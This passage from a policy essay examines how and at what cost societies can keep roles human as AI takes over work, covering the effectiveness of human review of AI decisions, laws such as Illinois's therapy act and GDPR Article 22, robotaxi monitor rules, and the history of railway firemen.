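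A larger trial in Norway found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The experienced endoscopists found polyps of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before and 27.2% after, a difference that chance could easily explain. But AI hadn't improved their detection rate while they used it, so they may never have depended on it. The inexperienced endoscopists did better with AI and showed no significant gain or loss after it was removed.

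These studies don't establish that AI generally erodes skill, but a hospital can already measure how well its own doctors work without AI.

### The break-even point for human review

Suppose an AI decides 10,000 benefit claims and gets 200 wrong. A caseworker reviews every claim and catches half the errors, but she also reverses some of the 9,800 correct decisions.

| Correct decisions she wrongly reverses | Errors she corrects | Errors she adds | Errors after review | Share of her reversals that are right |
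|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 100 | 49 | 149 | 67% |
| 1.02% | 100 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 3% | 100 | 294 | 394 | 25% |

She breaks even when she wrongly reverses about 1% of correct decisions. If she reverses 3%, she nearly doubles the number of errors. More generally, if the AI's error rate is e and the reviewer catches a share c of its errors, the highest rate of wrong reversals she can afford is:

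f = c × e / (1 − e)

If a new model cuts the AI's errors to 0.2%, f falls to 0.1%, so the caseworker would have to leave 999 of every 1,000 correct decisions alone to break even.

If the AI is much better than the caseworker, her overrides will usually make the results worse, but if she never overrides it, she has no effect on the decisions. Requiring more overrides doesn't solve the problem. Green notes that some official guidance treats decisions as fully automated if staff agree with the algorithm too often. But if the office required the caseworker to override 10% of decisions, at most 200 of her 1,000 overrides could be right.

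The office can check whether her reversals do more good than harm by re-examining a sample of them. If all errors are equally bad, more than half of the reversals need to be right. If she reviews only refusals, and wrongly refusing a family does four times as much harm as wrongly paying one, it is enough for more than one in five to be right.

### When overrides have helped

Human review can be more than a formality and still make decisions worse. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied bail judges in an American city who could overrule an algorithm's advice on releasing defendants before trial. According to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), the judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain. The misconduct rate among the people they released was 2.4 percentage points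 higher than if the algorithm had released the same number. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most judges' overrides were no better than random.

The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They relied more on relevant facts that it ignored, such as drug use. The weaker judges became harsher towards everyone after hearing a case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime.

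Other evidence is more favourable to human reviewers. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, finds no sign that judges rely too much on algorithms. In the first randomised field trial, judges followed the algorithm's advice 70% of the time, and their error rates didn't change. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) reports that replacing the judge with the algorithm or a language model would have produced worse classifications.

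The most encouraging result comes from a child protection trial covering 4,681 reports of possible abuse or neglect (Grimon and Mills, 2025, *Better Together?*). Teams of social workers decided which families to investigate, and for a random set of families they could consult an algorithm's risk score. Children in those families had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injury, although the teams investigated no more families overall. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams with the score also did better than the algorithm would have done alone, but they could not test this directly because letting the algorithm decide was legally and practically impossible.

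The teams knew things the score left out, discussed each case together and could ignore the score. But the score was a fairly simple statistical prediction from past records. An AI that could also analyse the new allegation and the team's notes would leave the social workers with less to add. Human review is therefore most likely to improve decisions where people can get information the AI doesn't have, for instance by visiting the family.

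### Setting aims and handling exceptions

The office could stop asking the caseworker to check every claim. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a human "in the loop", who approves each decision, from one "on the loop", who watches for exceptions, and one "over the loop", who sets objectives and reviews overall results. A senior official could decide how much worse a wrongful refusal is than a wrongful payment, and could require a person to decide any claim where a refusal might leave a family homeless. If that covered 300 of the 10,000 claims, the same total time would allow about 67 minutes for each, instead of two.

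People who review overall results can also see failures that are hard to spot case by case. Sánchez describes a sepsis prediction tool that hundreds of American hospitals used before anyone independently tested it. It missed two thirds of cases, and doctors couldn't easily tell because they saw its alerts one patient at a time. But someone who watches only the totals may notice harm to a particular family too late, so staff should also examine a random sample of the claims that AI decides alone.

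### Making individual review real

Where a person must decide each case, she can record her own view before seeing the AI's. Green considers this promising. It also gives the reviewer regular practice at judging cases unaided, without depriving anyone of the AI's help. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends asking reviewers for reasons when they agree as well as when they disagree, so that agreeing is no longer easier than disagreeing. A reviewer also needs time to read the file and a way to get information herself, such as phoning the applicant.

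Managers must not punish the person in the reserved role for reasonable disagreement with the AI. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) found that when an algorithm recommended leniency, judges' lenient bail decisions increased by 40% in marginal cases. One explanation is that judges expected less blame for a mistake if the algorithm had recommended the decision. A hospital could reduce this effect by investigating mistakes in the same way whether staff followed the AI or overrode it.

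### Roles kept for accountability or presence

Some roles should stay human even if the person in them never improves a decision. If a doctor is there so that a patient doesn't hear a terminal diagnosis alone, it doesn't matter how often she overrides the AI. The hospital should ask whether she stayed long enough, answered the patient's questions and was someone the patient wanted there.

Accountability requires more, because a judge can't properly answer for a prison sentence if she didn't understand the case or couldn't have refused to impose it. She may agree with the AI every time and still do her job if she has considered the evidence and can defend the sentence in her own words. A court could test this by asking another judge to question her about a sample of her rulings. If she can't explain them, she is only there to take the blame, like the investigators in Detroit.

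### Signs of an empty role

An institution can look for an empty role in several ways, none of which is reliable alone.

| What to measure | Warning sign | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | No overrides, though the AI is known to make errors | Frequent overrides may be wrong |
| Time per case | Less time than it takes to read the file | A slow reviewer may not be thinking |
| Response to planted errors | She approves most of them | The planted errors may be too easy or too hard |
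| Her view before seeing the AI's | She nearly always drops it when the AI disagrees | The AI may be right |
| Unaided performance | It falls from year to year | Cases may have become harder |

If the AI has a 2% error rate and a caseworker has approved 2,000 claims in a row, she has probably missed about 40 errors. But *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that a high correction rate doesn't prove good oversight either, and recommends also reviewing individual cases. The time spent on each case is an even weaker guide, since the workers in Beck and colleagues' study spent an average of 55 seconds on each figure whether they judged it correctly or not.

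Planting errors is the most direct way to test whether a reviewer is checking. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which is about software, recommends measuring how many a reviewer catches over time. A benefits office could use invented applicants, so that no real family loses support if the caseworker misses an error. The test should include errors of judgement as well as wrong digits, and enough of them to give a fair result. With only 20 planted errors, a caseworker who catches half on average could easily score from 6 to 14.

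If she misses most of them, the office can first give her more time and better information, then test her again. If that doesn't help, it should move her to handling the exceptions or meeting applicants, and stop telling people that a human checked their claim.

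## Choosing the legal means of keeping a role human

A law can reserve a whole job for people, or only the job title or the final decision. It can also just require that a human be present or that customers be able to ask for one. These rules may sound similar to voters, but some need far fewer people than others.

### How many people each kind of rule needs

A hypothetical health service provides 90,000 appointments a year. In each one, a doctor spends 10 minutes reading the notes and test results, 5 minutes choosing a treatment and 15 minutes explaining it to the patient. Each doctor has 1,500 hours a year for appointments, so the service employs 30 doctors. AI then becomes able to do all three tasks for less money.

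| What the law reserves | What AI may do | People the service still needs |
|---|---|---|
| The whole job | Office work only | 30 doctors |
| The title "doctor" | Everything, under another name | None |
| The final decision | Read the notes, recommend a treatment and explain it | 5 doctors |
| A human's presence during the explanation | Read the notes and choose the treatment | 15 people, not necessarily doctors |
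| The option to ask for a human, if 10% of patients use it | Everything for the other 90% | 3 doctors |

The last three figures could easily be lower. If doctors approved each treatment in 30 seconds, half of one doctor's time would cover all the decisions. If patients who asked for a human had to wait six weeks, far fewer than 10% would ask.

### Therapy in Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, in force since August 2025, comes close to reserving a whole job for humans. Only a licensed professional may provide therapy to the public in the state. AI can schedule appointments, process bills and keep notes, though a therapist needs the client's written consent to use it on recorded sessions. AI may not make therapeutic decisions on its own, detect emotions or communicate with clients therapeutically. The ban on therapeutic communication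 covers offering empathy or reassurance to someone in distress, so it would still apply if AI became better at this than therapists.

Other parts of the Act are looser. AI may draft a treatment plan if a therapist reviews and approves it, but the Act sets no standard for the review. It also exempts self-help materials that don't claim to offer therapy, so a company might try to sell a chatbot that comforts people at night as a self-help product. If courts allowed that, the Act would do more to restrict the use of the word "therapy" than to keep the work with human therapists.

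The Act's stated purpose is to protect people who seek therapy. Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Illinois Enacts Act Prohibiting AI Therapy* (2025) quotes a description of the law that adds a second aim, protecting "the jobs of Illinois' thousands of qualified behavioral health providers". Both aims support the Act as long as AI therapy is risky. If trials later showed that patients did better with AI, relaxing the Act would help patients but put those jobs at risk. Other states may face the same conflict, since Orrick's *Illinois Enacts Law Regulating AI with Sweeping Implications for Behavioral Health Delivery* (2025) compares the Act with efforts in Utah and Colorado.

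Some school districts have instead restricted AI use by students, the people teachers serve. In September 2026, New York City announced a ban on student use of generative AI in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (2026). A ban on student use may change how children learn, but it doesn't by itself keep a teacher in the classroom or stop a district from using AI to plan lessons and mark homework.

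### Directors, authors and inventors

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware. The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* requires a company's board to have at least one director, and every director must be a natural person (a human being). A company run almost entirely by AI could comply with a single human director, who could approve its decisions by email.

The law also protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers and employees, or from carefully chosen experts. This wording refers to people, so it may not cover a report that comes straight from an AI system, but a human officer could pass the report on. The section on officers, such as the chief executive, doesn't require them to be natural persons, and the courts would have to decide whether an AI could hold one of those posts. The natural-person rule for directors reliably gives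 shareholders a person they can remove and sue, but it does little to keep humans managing the company.

In a note for the *Hastings Law Journal*, Daeenabi argues that companies should be free to appoint AI directors alongside human ones. The rule that directors must be natural persons has largely historical origins, and it fits poorly with the freedom American law usually gives businesses. The argument is reasonable if shareholders bear the risk, but weaker when a company can harm people who never agreed to deal with an AI board, because they may want a person to answer for what the company did.

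US copyright law reserves the title of author, and the legal benefits that come with it, for humans. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register a picture made by his AI system, the Creativity Machine, and named the machine as the author. The US Copyright Office refused, and a federal appeals court upheld the refusal. On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined without comment to hear the case (Bomboy, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*, 2026). That left the human-authorship rule in place, but the Court could still take up the question in a future case (Morgan Lewis, *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted Works*, 2026).

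Anyone may still sell a novel written entirely by AI, but the publisher has no copyright in it, so a rival can copy it and sell it for less. This makes such novels less profitable. A publisher can avoid the problem by adding a human contribution, but Knobbe Martens' *Thaler v. Perlmutter* points out that the case didn't settle how much is enough. Thaler had waived any argument that he was the author himself, so the court never had to decide the much more common case of someone who uses AI and claims authorship of the result.

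Patents work in a similar way. The USPTO's *Revised inventorship guidance for AI-assisted inventions* (2025) confirms that only natural persons can be inventors and applies the same legal test whether or not they used AI. It replaced 2024 guidance that set out five principles for judging AI-assisted inventions. Mondaq's *USPTO Issues Superseding Guidance on Inventorship for AI-Assisted Inventions* suggests that recognising a valuable AI output, or writing an insightful prompt, may now be enough to make someone an inventor. If so, a drug company could name as the inventor one chemist who picked the best of a thousand molecules designed by AI. The company would then meet the requirement for a human inventor while needing fewer chemists.

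### The right to contest an automated decision

European data protection law partly reserves the final decision for humans. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing someone a loan. In *Explaining automated decision-making*, Rijo (2026) traces the idea to a 1978 French law that barred courts from judging human behaviour by automated processing alone.

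Article 22's broad exceptions let an organisation fully automate a decision if doing so is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give her own view and contest the decision. So Article 22 reserves some decisions for humans, but for others it only lets people ask for human involvement. PANELFIT's *Right to obtain human intervention on the part of the controller* explains that the reviewer needs the authority and ability to change the decision, and should assess all the relevant data, including anything new the person provides.

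The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 under Article 22. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's software automatically suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently removed some whose ratings stayed low. Drivers lost their Uber income while suspended. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered events from 2018 to 2022. Uber has stopped the practice and appealed the fine, and no court has yet given a final ruling.

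In March, EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected to a European Commission proposal to loosen Article 22. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that member states had dropped the change from a draft compromise. They agreed their negotiating position in October 2026 (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*) and still have to negotiate the final text with the European Parliament. The existing article applies until they finish.

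Britain has already loosened its version. Since 5 February 2026, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* has allowed most significant decisions to be fully automated, provided people can find out about them, respond, contest them and get a human to intervene. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes this as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards".

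The British Act counts a decision as automated if it involved no "meaningful human involvement", and lets ministers define what that means, with Parliament's approval. A future government could therefore weaken or strengthen the rule without passing a new Act. The test is much weaker for the intelligence services, whose decisions escape the rules on automation if a human merely had an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. An override button that nobody ever used might be enough. The police can withhold the usual safeguards if telling a suspect about an automated decision would damage an investigation, but a person must then reconsider the decision as soon as is practicable. This is a better rule, because a review that nobody has to request helps people who don't know they have anything to contest.

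Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI, such as systems that assess benefit claims or job applicants, to build it so that people can understand its limits, override it and stop it. A system can meet this requirement even if its overseer rarely intervenes. The duty doesn't apply yet. In June 2026 the EU Council gave final approval to an amendment postponing the Act's high-risk duties, as reported in EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The amendment came into force on 27 July and moved the start date to 2 December 2027 for uses like these, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. In California, businesses that use automated decision-making will have new duties from January 2027.

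### Softer means

Governments, employers and unions can also encourage human work without requiring it by law. Each method puts the cost on someone different.

| Means | How it keeps people in the role | Who pays | How to evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Only trained people may practise | Customers, and trainees who pay for courses | One licence holder lends her name to thousands of AI consultations |
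| Staffing ratio | A hospital needs, say, one nurse for every five patients | The hospital and its funders | Count managers as nurses, or give nurses nothing to do |
| "Human-made" label | Buyers who want human work can find it | Those buyers | Label AI work as human |
| Subsidy | Human work becomes cheaper for the employer | Taxpayers | Claim for staff who only sign AI's work |
| Tax on automation | AI becomes more expensive | Firms that use AI, and their customers | Run the AI abroad, or call it ordinary software |
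| Public employment | The government hires people itself | Taxpayers | Contract the work out to a firm that uses AI |
| Collective agreement | A union and an employer agree not to replace staff | The employer and its customers | Move work to contractors or firms outside the agreement |

Subsidies and taxes can have the same effect on an employer's choice. Suppose a clinic pays $50 for a doctor to explain a diagnosis and $5 for AI to do it, and patients will pay $30 more for the doctor. The doctor costs $45 more but brings in only $30 more, so the clinic will choose AI. A subsidy of just over $15 for each human explanation, or a tax of just over $15 on each AI one, would make the doctor more profitable. The subsidy spreads the cost over all taxpayers, while the tax makes care more expensive for patients who were happy with AI. If the cost of AI then falls to $1, the government has to raise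 the subsidy or tax to just over $19 to keep the doctor more profitable.

Licensing and staffing ratios don't have to keep up with the price of AI in this way. A ratio sets how many people a hospital employs but doesn't ensure that they do anything useful, while a licence can require a skilled person for each consultation without limiting how many she takes on. Illinois could combine the two by capping the number of clients per therapist, which would make it harder for one therapist to approve AI plans for a whole city.

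The people who negotiate collective agreements know the work. A nurses' union, for example, is more likely than a legislature to know which bedside tasks matter. But if only one hospital has an agreement, cheaper rivals can undercut it, as they could the clinic that was alone in keeping its doctors, so agreements last longer when they cover a whole industry. They also protect current members better than future hires, since an employer can honour an agreement and still let the role disappear as staff retire.

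### A human who signs what AI wrote

The cheapest way to evade most of these rules is to pay someone just to sign. Whether this saves money depends on how likely the employer is to be caught. Suppose a proper review of an AI treatment plan costs $80 of a therapist's time and a glance costs almost nothing. Illinois can fine a provider up to $10,000 per violation. Even if the state always imposed the maximum, skipping the reviews would be profitable unless it caught more than one violation in 125. An inspector who sees only the signed plans may not catch any violations.

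Organisations can also split a decision so that none of them seems to have automated it. A credit agency's software scores a borrower, and a bank employee then rejects everyone below a certain score. The agency can argue that it made no decision, and the bank can argue that a person made it. In its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that the score can be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Rijo explains that this brought credit agencies, as well as lenders, within Article 22. The ruling is a useful model for other laws because under it the rules on automated decisions can cover the step that determined the outcome, even if someone else announced the result.

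Lawmakers can make signatures harder to sell by requiring more than a signature. LOTI and Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), written for London's public sector, recommends that human review be timely, meaningful and competent. An inspector could check this by planting errors or questioning reviewers about their cases. Authors and inventors usually have nobody to test them this way, because the person who signs is also the one who benefits.

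### A label nobody can check

A "human-made" label on a product such as a book or song needs independent proof. Buyers may be unable to spot a false label, just as customers in Conlon and Schwardmann's study couldn't tell AI-designed games from human-designed ones.

One option is to test the finished work with software that tries to detect AI. Suppose authors submit 10,000 books for a "human-written" label, and AI wrote 1,000 of them. The detector catches 80% of the AI books and wrongly flags 2% of the human ones. It flags 980 books, but 180 of those have human authors, who are denied the label and may lose their reputations. Another 200 AI books get the label. Dishonest authors can also revise their books until the detector passes them. If it then catches only 20% of the AI books, it flags 380 books, nearly half of them by innocent authors, and 800 AI books get the label.

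The organisation that awards the label could ask for proof of the process instead. Knobbe Martens advises people who want copyright in AI-related work to document their creative contribution, and drafts or recordings could serve the same purpose for a label. But AI can produce drafts too, and a record of every keystroke shows only that the words were typed by someone, who may have copied them from another screen. A digital signature can establish who vouched for a file and whether it has changed since, but not who wrote it.

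Proving that a person took part is much easier than proving that AI didn't. A hospital can show that a nurse was in the room for an hour, and a court can show that a judge opened the file and could explain her ruling. Neither can show what the nurse or judge was thinking, or that she hadn't consulted an AI the night before. To rule out AI completely, somebody has to watch the person work in a place without access to AI, as an invigilator does in an exam. That is practical for a potter in a workshop but not for a novelist who spends three years on a book.

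Labels are therefore most reliable when the customer is present, but they matter less there because a patient can see that a nurse is human and an audience can see a violinist. They would be most useful for online work such as therapy by video, where AI may be able to imitate a face and a voice. The provider would then have to prove some other way that a human is doing the work, and a sworn statement with heavy penalties for lying may be the best available method. The penalties would deter a well-known publisher more than a seller who can close one account and open another.

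### Services bought from abroad

The Illinois Act covers anyone who offers therapy to the public in the state, including over the internet, so a foreign company that advertised an AI therapist there would break the law. But Illinois would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no staff or money in the United States. European regulators could enforce their rules against Uber because it has a large business there. The drivers complained in France, and the Dutch authority took the case because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands.

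A government has more power over a foreign firm when the firm needs something from it. An inventor may be able to name an AI on a patent application in another country, but Goodwin's *USPTO Issues Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) explains that a US application based on the foreign one still can't name it. The patent office can refuse the patent without having to find or punish anybody. Similarly, a health ministry could refuse to pay for therapy from providers that don't let it inspect them, but that wouldn't stop someone from paying $10 a month for a foreign chatbot.

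Services delivered over the internet are the hardest to protect. If a country reserved animation for human artists, its studios could buy AI-made scenes abroad, and the country would lose the jobs without getting human-made films. Requiring the same proof of human work from importers would help only if inspectors could visit the foreign studios. Nurses, jurors and people required by law to ride in driverless vehicles don't face this problem, because they have to be physically present.

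### Matching the means to the reason

Some of these methods achieve little because they don't fit the reason for keeping the role human. A tax on automation can't secure a defendant's right to a human judge, since a rich government could pay the tax and install an AI. Reserving a whole job for humans is a poor way to satisfy some people's preference for a human, because it also binds everyone who would rather have a machine. An option to ask for a human suits a patient choosing a therapist, but a prisoner may not know he can ask or may fear that asking will count against him, so a court should provide the human without being asked.

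The last row of the table concerns who controls a society's direction. The number of people employed hardly matters here, and the law has to specify which powers AI can't use without human involvement.

| Reason for keeping the role human | Means that fits | Means that fits badly |
|---|---|---|
| Price: people cost less than the compute they save | Usually none, or a subsidy or public job if the wage is too low to live on | A reserved job, which forces buyers to keep paying for people after AI becomes cheaper |
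| Preference: the customer wants a person | A label or an option to ask for a human, with a subsidy if an insurer won't pay | A reserved job, which overrides customers who want AI |
| Right: someone has a claim to a person | A reserved decision or a human's presence, provided automatically and publicly funded where necessary | A tax on automation, which an institution can pay instead of providing a person |
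| Authority: people should keep control of a society's direction | An office that only humans can hold, with powers they can't delegate to AI | A reserved title whose holder can leave every decision to AI |

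## Costing a reserved role before adopting it

After a government chooses a rule that fits its reason for keeping a role human, it still has to find out what the rule would cost. Most of the cost is usually in higher prices, not in a public budget, so voters may never see it. *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes the transport consultant Mark Fagan, who says policymakers can't easily choose a direction until they know the total effect on public value.

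### A method in five steps

1. **Count the roles kept.** Only roles that would disappear without the rule count, measured in full-time jobs.
2. **Add up the costs.** These are higher prices, the value of whatever people stop buying because of those prices, and any extra harm if people do the work less safely than AI.
3. **Subtract the value of the human.** Customers may like having a person there, and workers may prefer a job to the same money without one. Wages don't belong in this step, because the last step deals with them.
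4. **Divide by the number of roles.**
5. **Compare the result with paying the same people directly.** If the government could give each of them a full wage for less, the rule is an expensive way to support their incomes and needs some other justification.

### What cities and states have done about driverless taxis

In October 2026 the Minneapolis city council passed an ordinance that would have reserved a role for humans in driverless taxis by requiring a safety monitor in each one from October 2027. The monitor would have needed a driving licence and earned at least the minimum wage, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council to vote on robotaxi regulation Thursday* (2026). Supporters wanted to protect thousands of rideshare drivers. Opponents said driverless cars would be safer and couldn't discriminate against disabled passengers, as some drivers do.

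Mayor Jacob Frey considered the ordinance "a back door ban" and vetoed it. MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules* (2026) reports that seven council members voted to override him, two fewer than they needed. In the same week, neighbouring St. Paul told its planning commission to study the subject first.

Other places have kept human drivers by not changing the law. After pressure from unions, including one that represents over 70,000 app drivers, the Massachusetts governor's office dropped a provision that would have legalised driverless taxis. In 2025, Boston's city council had considered requiring a human safety operator, and in October 2026 drivers' unions testified in neighbouring Cambridge against Waymo, the largest driverless taxi company (Petersen (2026), *Drivers' unions rally against Waymo*). An Illinois bill on autonomous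 vehicles had stalled by mid-November while lawmakers weighed a pilot programme against drivers' fears of losing work, according to Shepherd (2026), in *Waymo cars map Chicago while AV bill stalls*.

As of June 2026, the mayor, the taxi lobby and unions had kept Waymo out of New York City, although it was operating in ten other American cities (Popa, *New York City has defeated Waymo*, 2026). Governor Kathy Hochul had already withdrawn a plan to allow robotaxis elsewhere in the state (IT之家, *纽约叫停自动驾驶出租车扩张计划，Waymo 表示失望*, 2026). Uber and Waymo spent more than $15 million lobbying New York State officials in the first half of 2026, partly for other aims, such as changes to car insurance (Jefferson, *Uber and Waymo Have Spent More Than $15M This Year*, 2026). Both sides have reasons to exaggerate, so a city should do its own costing.

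### How safe the cars are

The most detailed crash data come from Waymo itself. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 |

The figures for human drivers cover similar streets in the same cities. Waymo must report its crashes to the federal road safety regulator, so outsiders can check its counts. According to Quartz (2026), the research has passed peer review and includes work with the reinsurer Swiss Re, but analysts point out that the cars use only urban roads Waymo has mapped in advance.

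Waymo's cars have had about 3 serious crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. The gap is too large to be due to chance, but 3 is still a small number of crashes. The US has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so Waymo hasn't yet driven far enough to show how often its cars kill someone. Waymo avoids about four times as many injury crashes per mile in San Francisco as in Phoenix, mainly because human drivers crash more in San Francisco.

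A city should not use these figures for lorries, because the human benchmark leaves out freeways. Lorries need a separate costing, and the national total would be large. The United States had about 2.2 million heavy truck drivers in 2024, with median pay of about $57,000.

### A monitor in every driverless taxi

Suppose a city like Minneapolis requires a monitor in each driverless taxi, and the taxis cover 100 million miles a year. The crash rates in this example are Waymo's, and the other figures are invented. The taxis average 12.5 miles an hour including waiting time, so monitors work 8 million hours a year, equal to 4,000 full-time jobs. Each hour costs the company $16 in wages (roughly the minimum wage in Minneapolis) and $4 in payroll taxes and insurance, for a total of $20. This adds $1.60 per mile, which passengers pay.

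Without the rule, lower fares would lead people to travel another 40 million miles. Passengers value those miles at amounts ranging from the lower fare to the higher one, so they lose an average of $0.80 per mile not traveled, half the $1.60 fare difference. Passengers value the monitor's company at 10 cents a mile. Each monitor would give up $2,000 a year to earn their income from the job rather than receive it without the job.

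| | Per year | Per job |
|---|---|---|
| Higher fares | $160m | $40,000 |
| Trips not taken | $32m | $8,000 |
| Extra crashes | $0 | $0 |
| Value to passengers | −$10m | −$2,500 |
| Value to monitors | −$8m | −$2,000 |
| Net cost | $174m | $43,500 |

A monitor earns $32,000 a year. If raising a dollar in tax costs the economy an extra 10 cents, paying the same person that amount directly would cost $35,200, which is $8,300 less than the rule costs. The city could spend less if some of these workers found other work, because it would replace only part of their income. But the city would have to actually make these payments. If it rejected the rule and paid nothing, passengers would gain and drivers would lose.

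A temporary payment would cost even less. Time magazine reported that in the early 1960s a railway agreed to pay dismissed telegraphers 60% of their annual earnings for up to five years. On those terms a monitor would receive up to $96,000, which would cost $105,600 including the cost of raising the tax. The rule would cost more than that in about two and a half years.

### Which assumptions flip the answer

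The AI's crash rate can reverse the result. Suppose the city values preventing a serious or fatal crash at $3 million and any other injury crash at $100,000. At Waymo's rates, 100 million miles would involve about one serious crash and 66 others. A monitor who prevented all of them would save only $2,400 per job, which wouldn't cover the $8,300.

If the AI crashed as often as human drivers do, there would be 21 serious crashes and 356 others, costing $98.6 million in total. The rule would then be cheaper than direct payment if monitors prevented just over a third of that harm. The evidence on people who watch for rare AI errors is discouraging, but a monitor with a brake pedal might prevent that much. So a city could reasonably require a new company with no safety record to use monitors, but not Waymo.

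The rule would also be better than direct payment if passengers valued the monitor at more than about 43 cents a mile, or a little over $2 on a five-mile trip. If enough passengers valued it at more than $1.60 a mile, companies could profitably offer monitors without a rule.

If Frey was right that the ordinance amounted to a ban, people would drive the 100 million miles themselves, and there would be about 20 more serious crashes and 290 more of the others each year. That harm comes to about $22,000 a year for each driver's job. The city's taxis would need no sensors or onboard computers, which might save passengers as much, but the savings would not go to the people injured.

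### Firemen on diesel locomotives

American railways kept a similar role for almost fifty years. The fireman on a steam locomotive shovelled coal and tended the fire. A diesel has no fire, and some early diesel trains ran with only an engineer in the cab. Horowitz's *The Diesel Firemen Issue on the Railroads* describes how the firemen's union threatened a strike at one railway in 1935 and won a national agreement in 1937 that put a fireman on most diesels.

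At the time, the agreement was estimated to add only $445,000 a year to the railways' payrolls and create some 700 jobs. But it required a fireman for each locomotive, so the cost grew as diesels replaced steam. By 1963 the railways employed about 40,000 firemen. The cost of requiring a monitor in each car could grow in the same way, so a city should estimate it for the fleet it expects in ten years as well as for the first few hundred cars.

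Canada ended the practice first. A royal commission found that two people in the cab were enough, and the Canadian Pacific Railway expected to eventually save $11.6 million a year by removing about 2,475 firemen, or roughly $4,700 per fireman. The union went on strike in May 1958 and gave in after three days.

In 1963, the US Congress imposed arbitration to prevent a national rail strike. The arbitrators found that firemen did useful work, but that on most freight trains the brakeman already in the cab made them unnecessary. They decided to eliminate 90% of the firemen's jobs. According to The Harvard Crimson (1963), only 3,500 of the 40,000 firemen would be dismissed, and most of the others could stay until they died, retired, resigned or were offered a comparable job.

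Emergency Board No. 154's *Report to the President* (1963) had recommended a similar approach earlier that year, treating the job separately from the person who held it. A railway could leave a job unfilled when its holder left, unless the union showed that this would endanger safety or overburden the remaining crew. Displaced workers, who had no control over the new technology, would have a right to retraining paid for by the railways with help from public funds.

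By 1970 the union wanted many of the jobs back. The railways told another presidential board that cutting 18,000 jobs had saved them over $1 billion in six years, and that restoring them would cost $233 million a year (Emergency Board No. 177, *Report to the President*, 1970). That is about $12,900 per job, although by the railways' own figures the roughly 20,000 firemen they still employed cost about $9,000 each. The union presented statistics linking a rise in accidents to the loss of firemen. The board found this evidence too weak to justify bringing them back, and recommended letting the role disappear as firemen left.

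Even that took so long that in 1985 a panel appointed by President Reagan was still recommending that about 5,000 remaining jobs be phased out, again by attrition (Los Angeles Times' *White House Panel Finds Railroad Firemen's Jobs*). The role lost its support because the neutral members of one board after another found that trains could run safely without it. It lasted as long as it did partly because the union could stop the country's railways with a strike, and so could keep reopening the question. The railways also had to protect the existing firemen before they could remove the role.

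### Petrol attendants in New Jersey

New Jersey has banned drivers from pumping their own petrol since 1949, originally for fire safety. That argument is weak now that drivers in other states fill their own tanks without trouble, but the ban remains. Economists have generally estimated its cost at a few cents a gallon. At 5 cents, a driver who buys 500 gallons a year would pay an extra $25, and all New Jersey drivers, who buy roughly 4 billion gallons a year, would pay about $200 million.

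Few people will campaign to save $25, especially if they like staying in the car when it rains. For decades New Jersey also had one of the lowest petrol taxes in the country, so its drivers often paid less than drivers in neighbouring states, even with attendants. The railways' costs, by contrast, fell on a few large companies that could calculate them and had good reason to fight them.

Oregon banned self-service gas in 1951 and lifted most of the ban in 2023. Stations may now make up to half their pumps self-service, and in the more populous counties they must keep attendants for customers who want help. The state could therefore stop requiring everyone to use an attendant while keeping the service for people who valued it.

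New Jersey's ban on self-service petrol has survived, which shows that a reserved role can be popular and affordable, but not that it is the best way to help attendants. A full costing would need to include attendants' wages, the higher price of petrol, and what drivers would pay for the service if they had a choice.

### Local work and work that can move abroad

The number of roles kept in the first year may also be misleading, because work that customers can buy online, such as software, can move abroad much faster than nursing.

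Suppose a country reserves 10,000 nursing jobs and 10,000 software jobs, and spends $20 million a year inspecting each field. Each year, 1% of the remaining nursing work and 30% of the remaining software work moves to foreign suppliers that use AI. These rates are invented, but 30% would be plausible if most software contracts lasted about three years and customers switched when their contracts expired.

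| Years after the rule begins | Nursing jobs left | Software jobs left | Inspection cost per nursing job | Inspection cost per software job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
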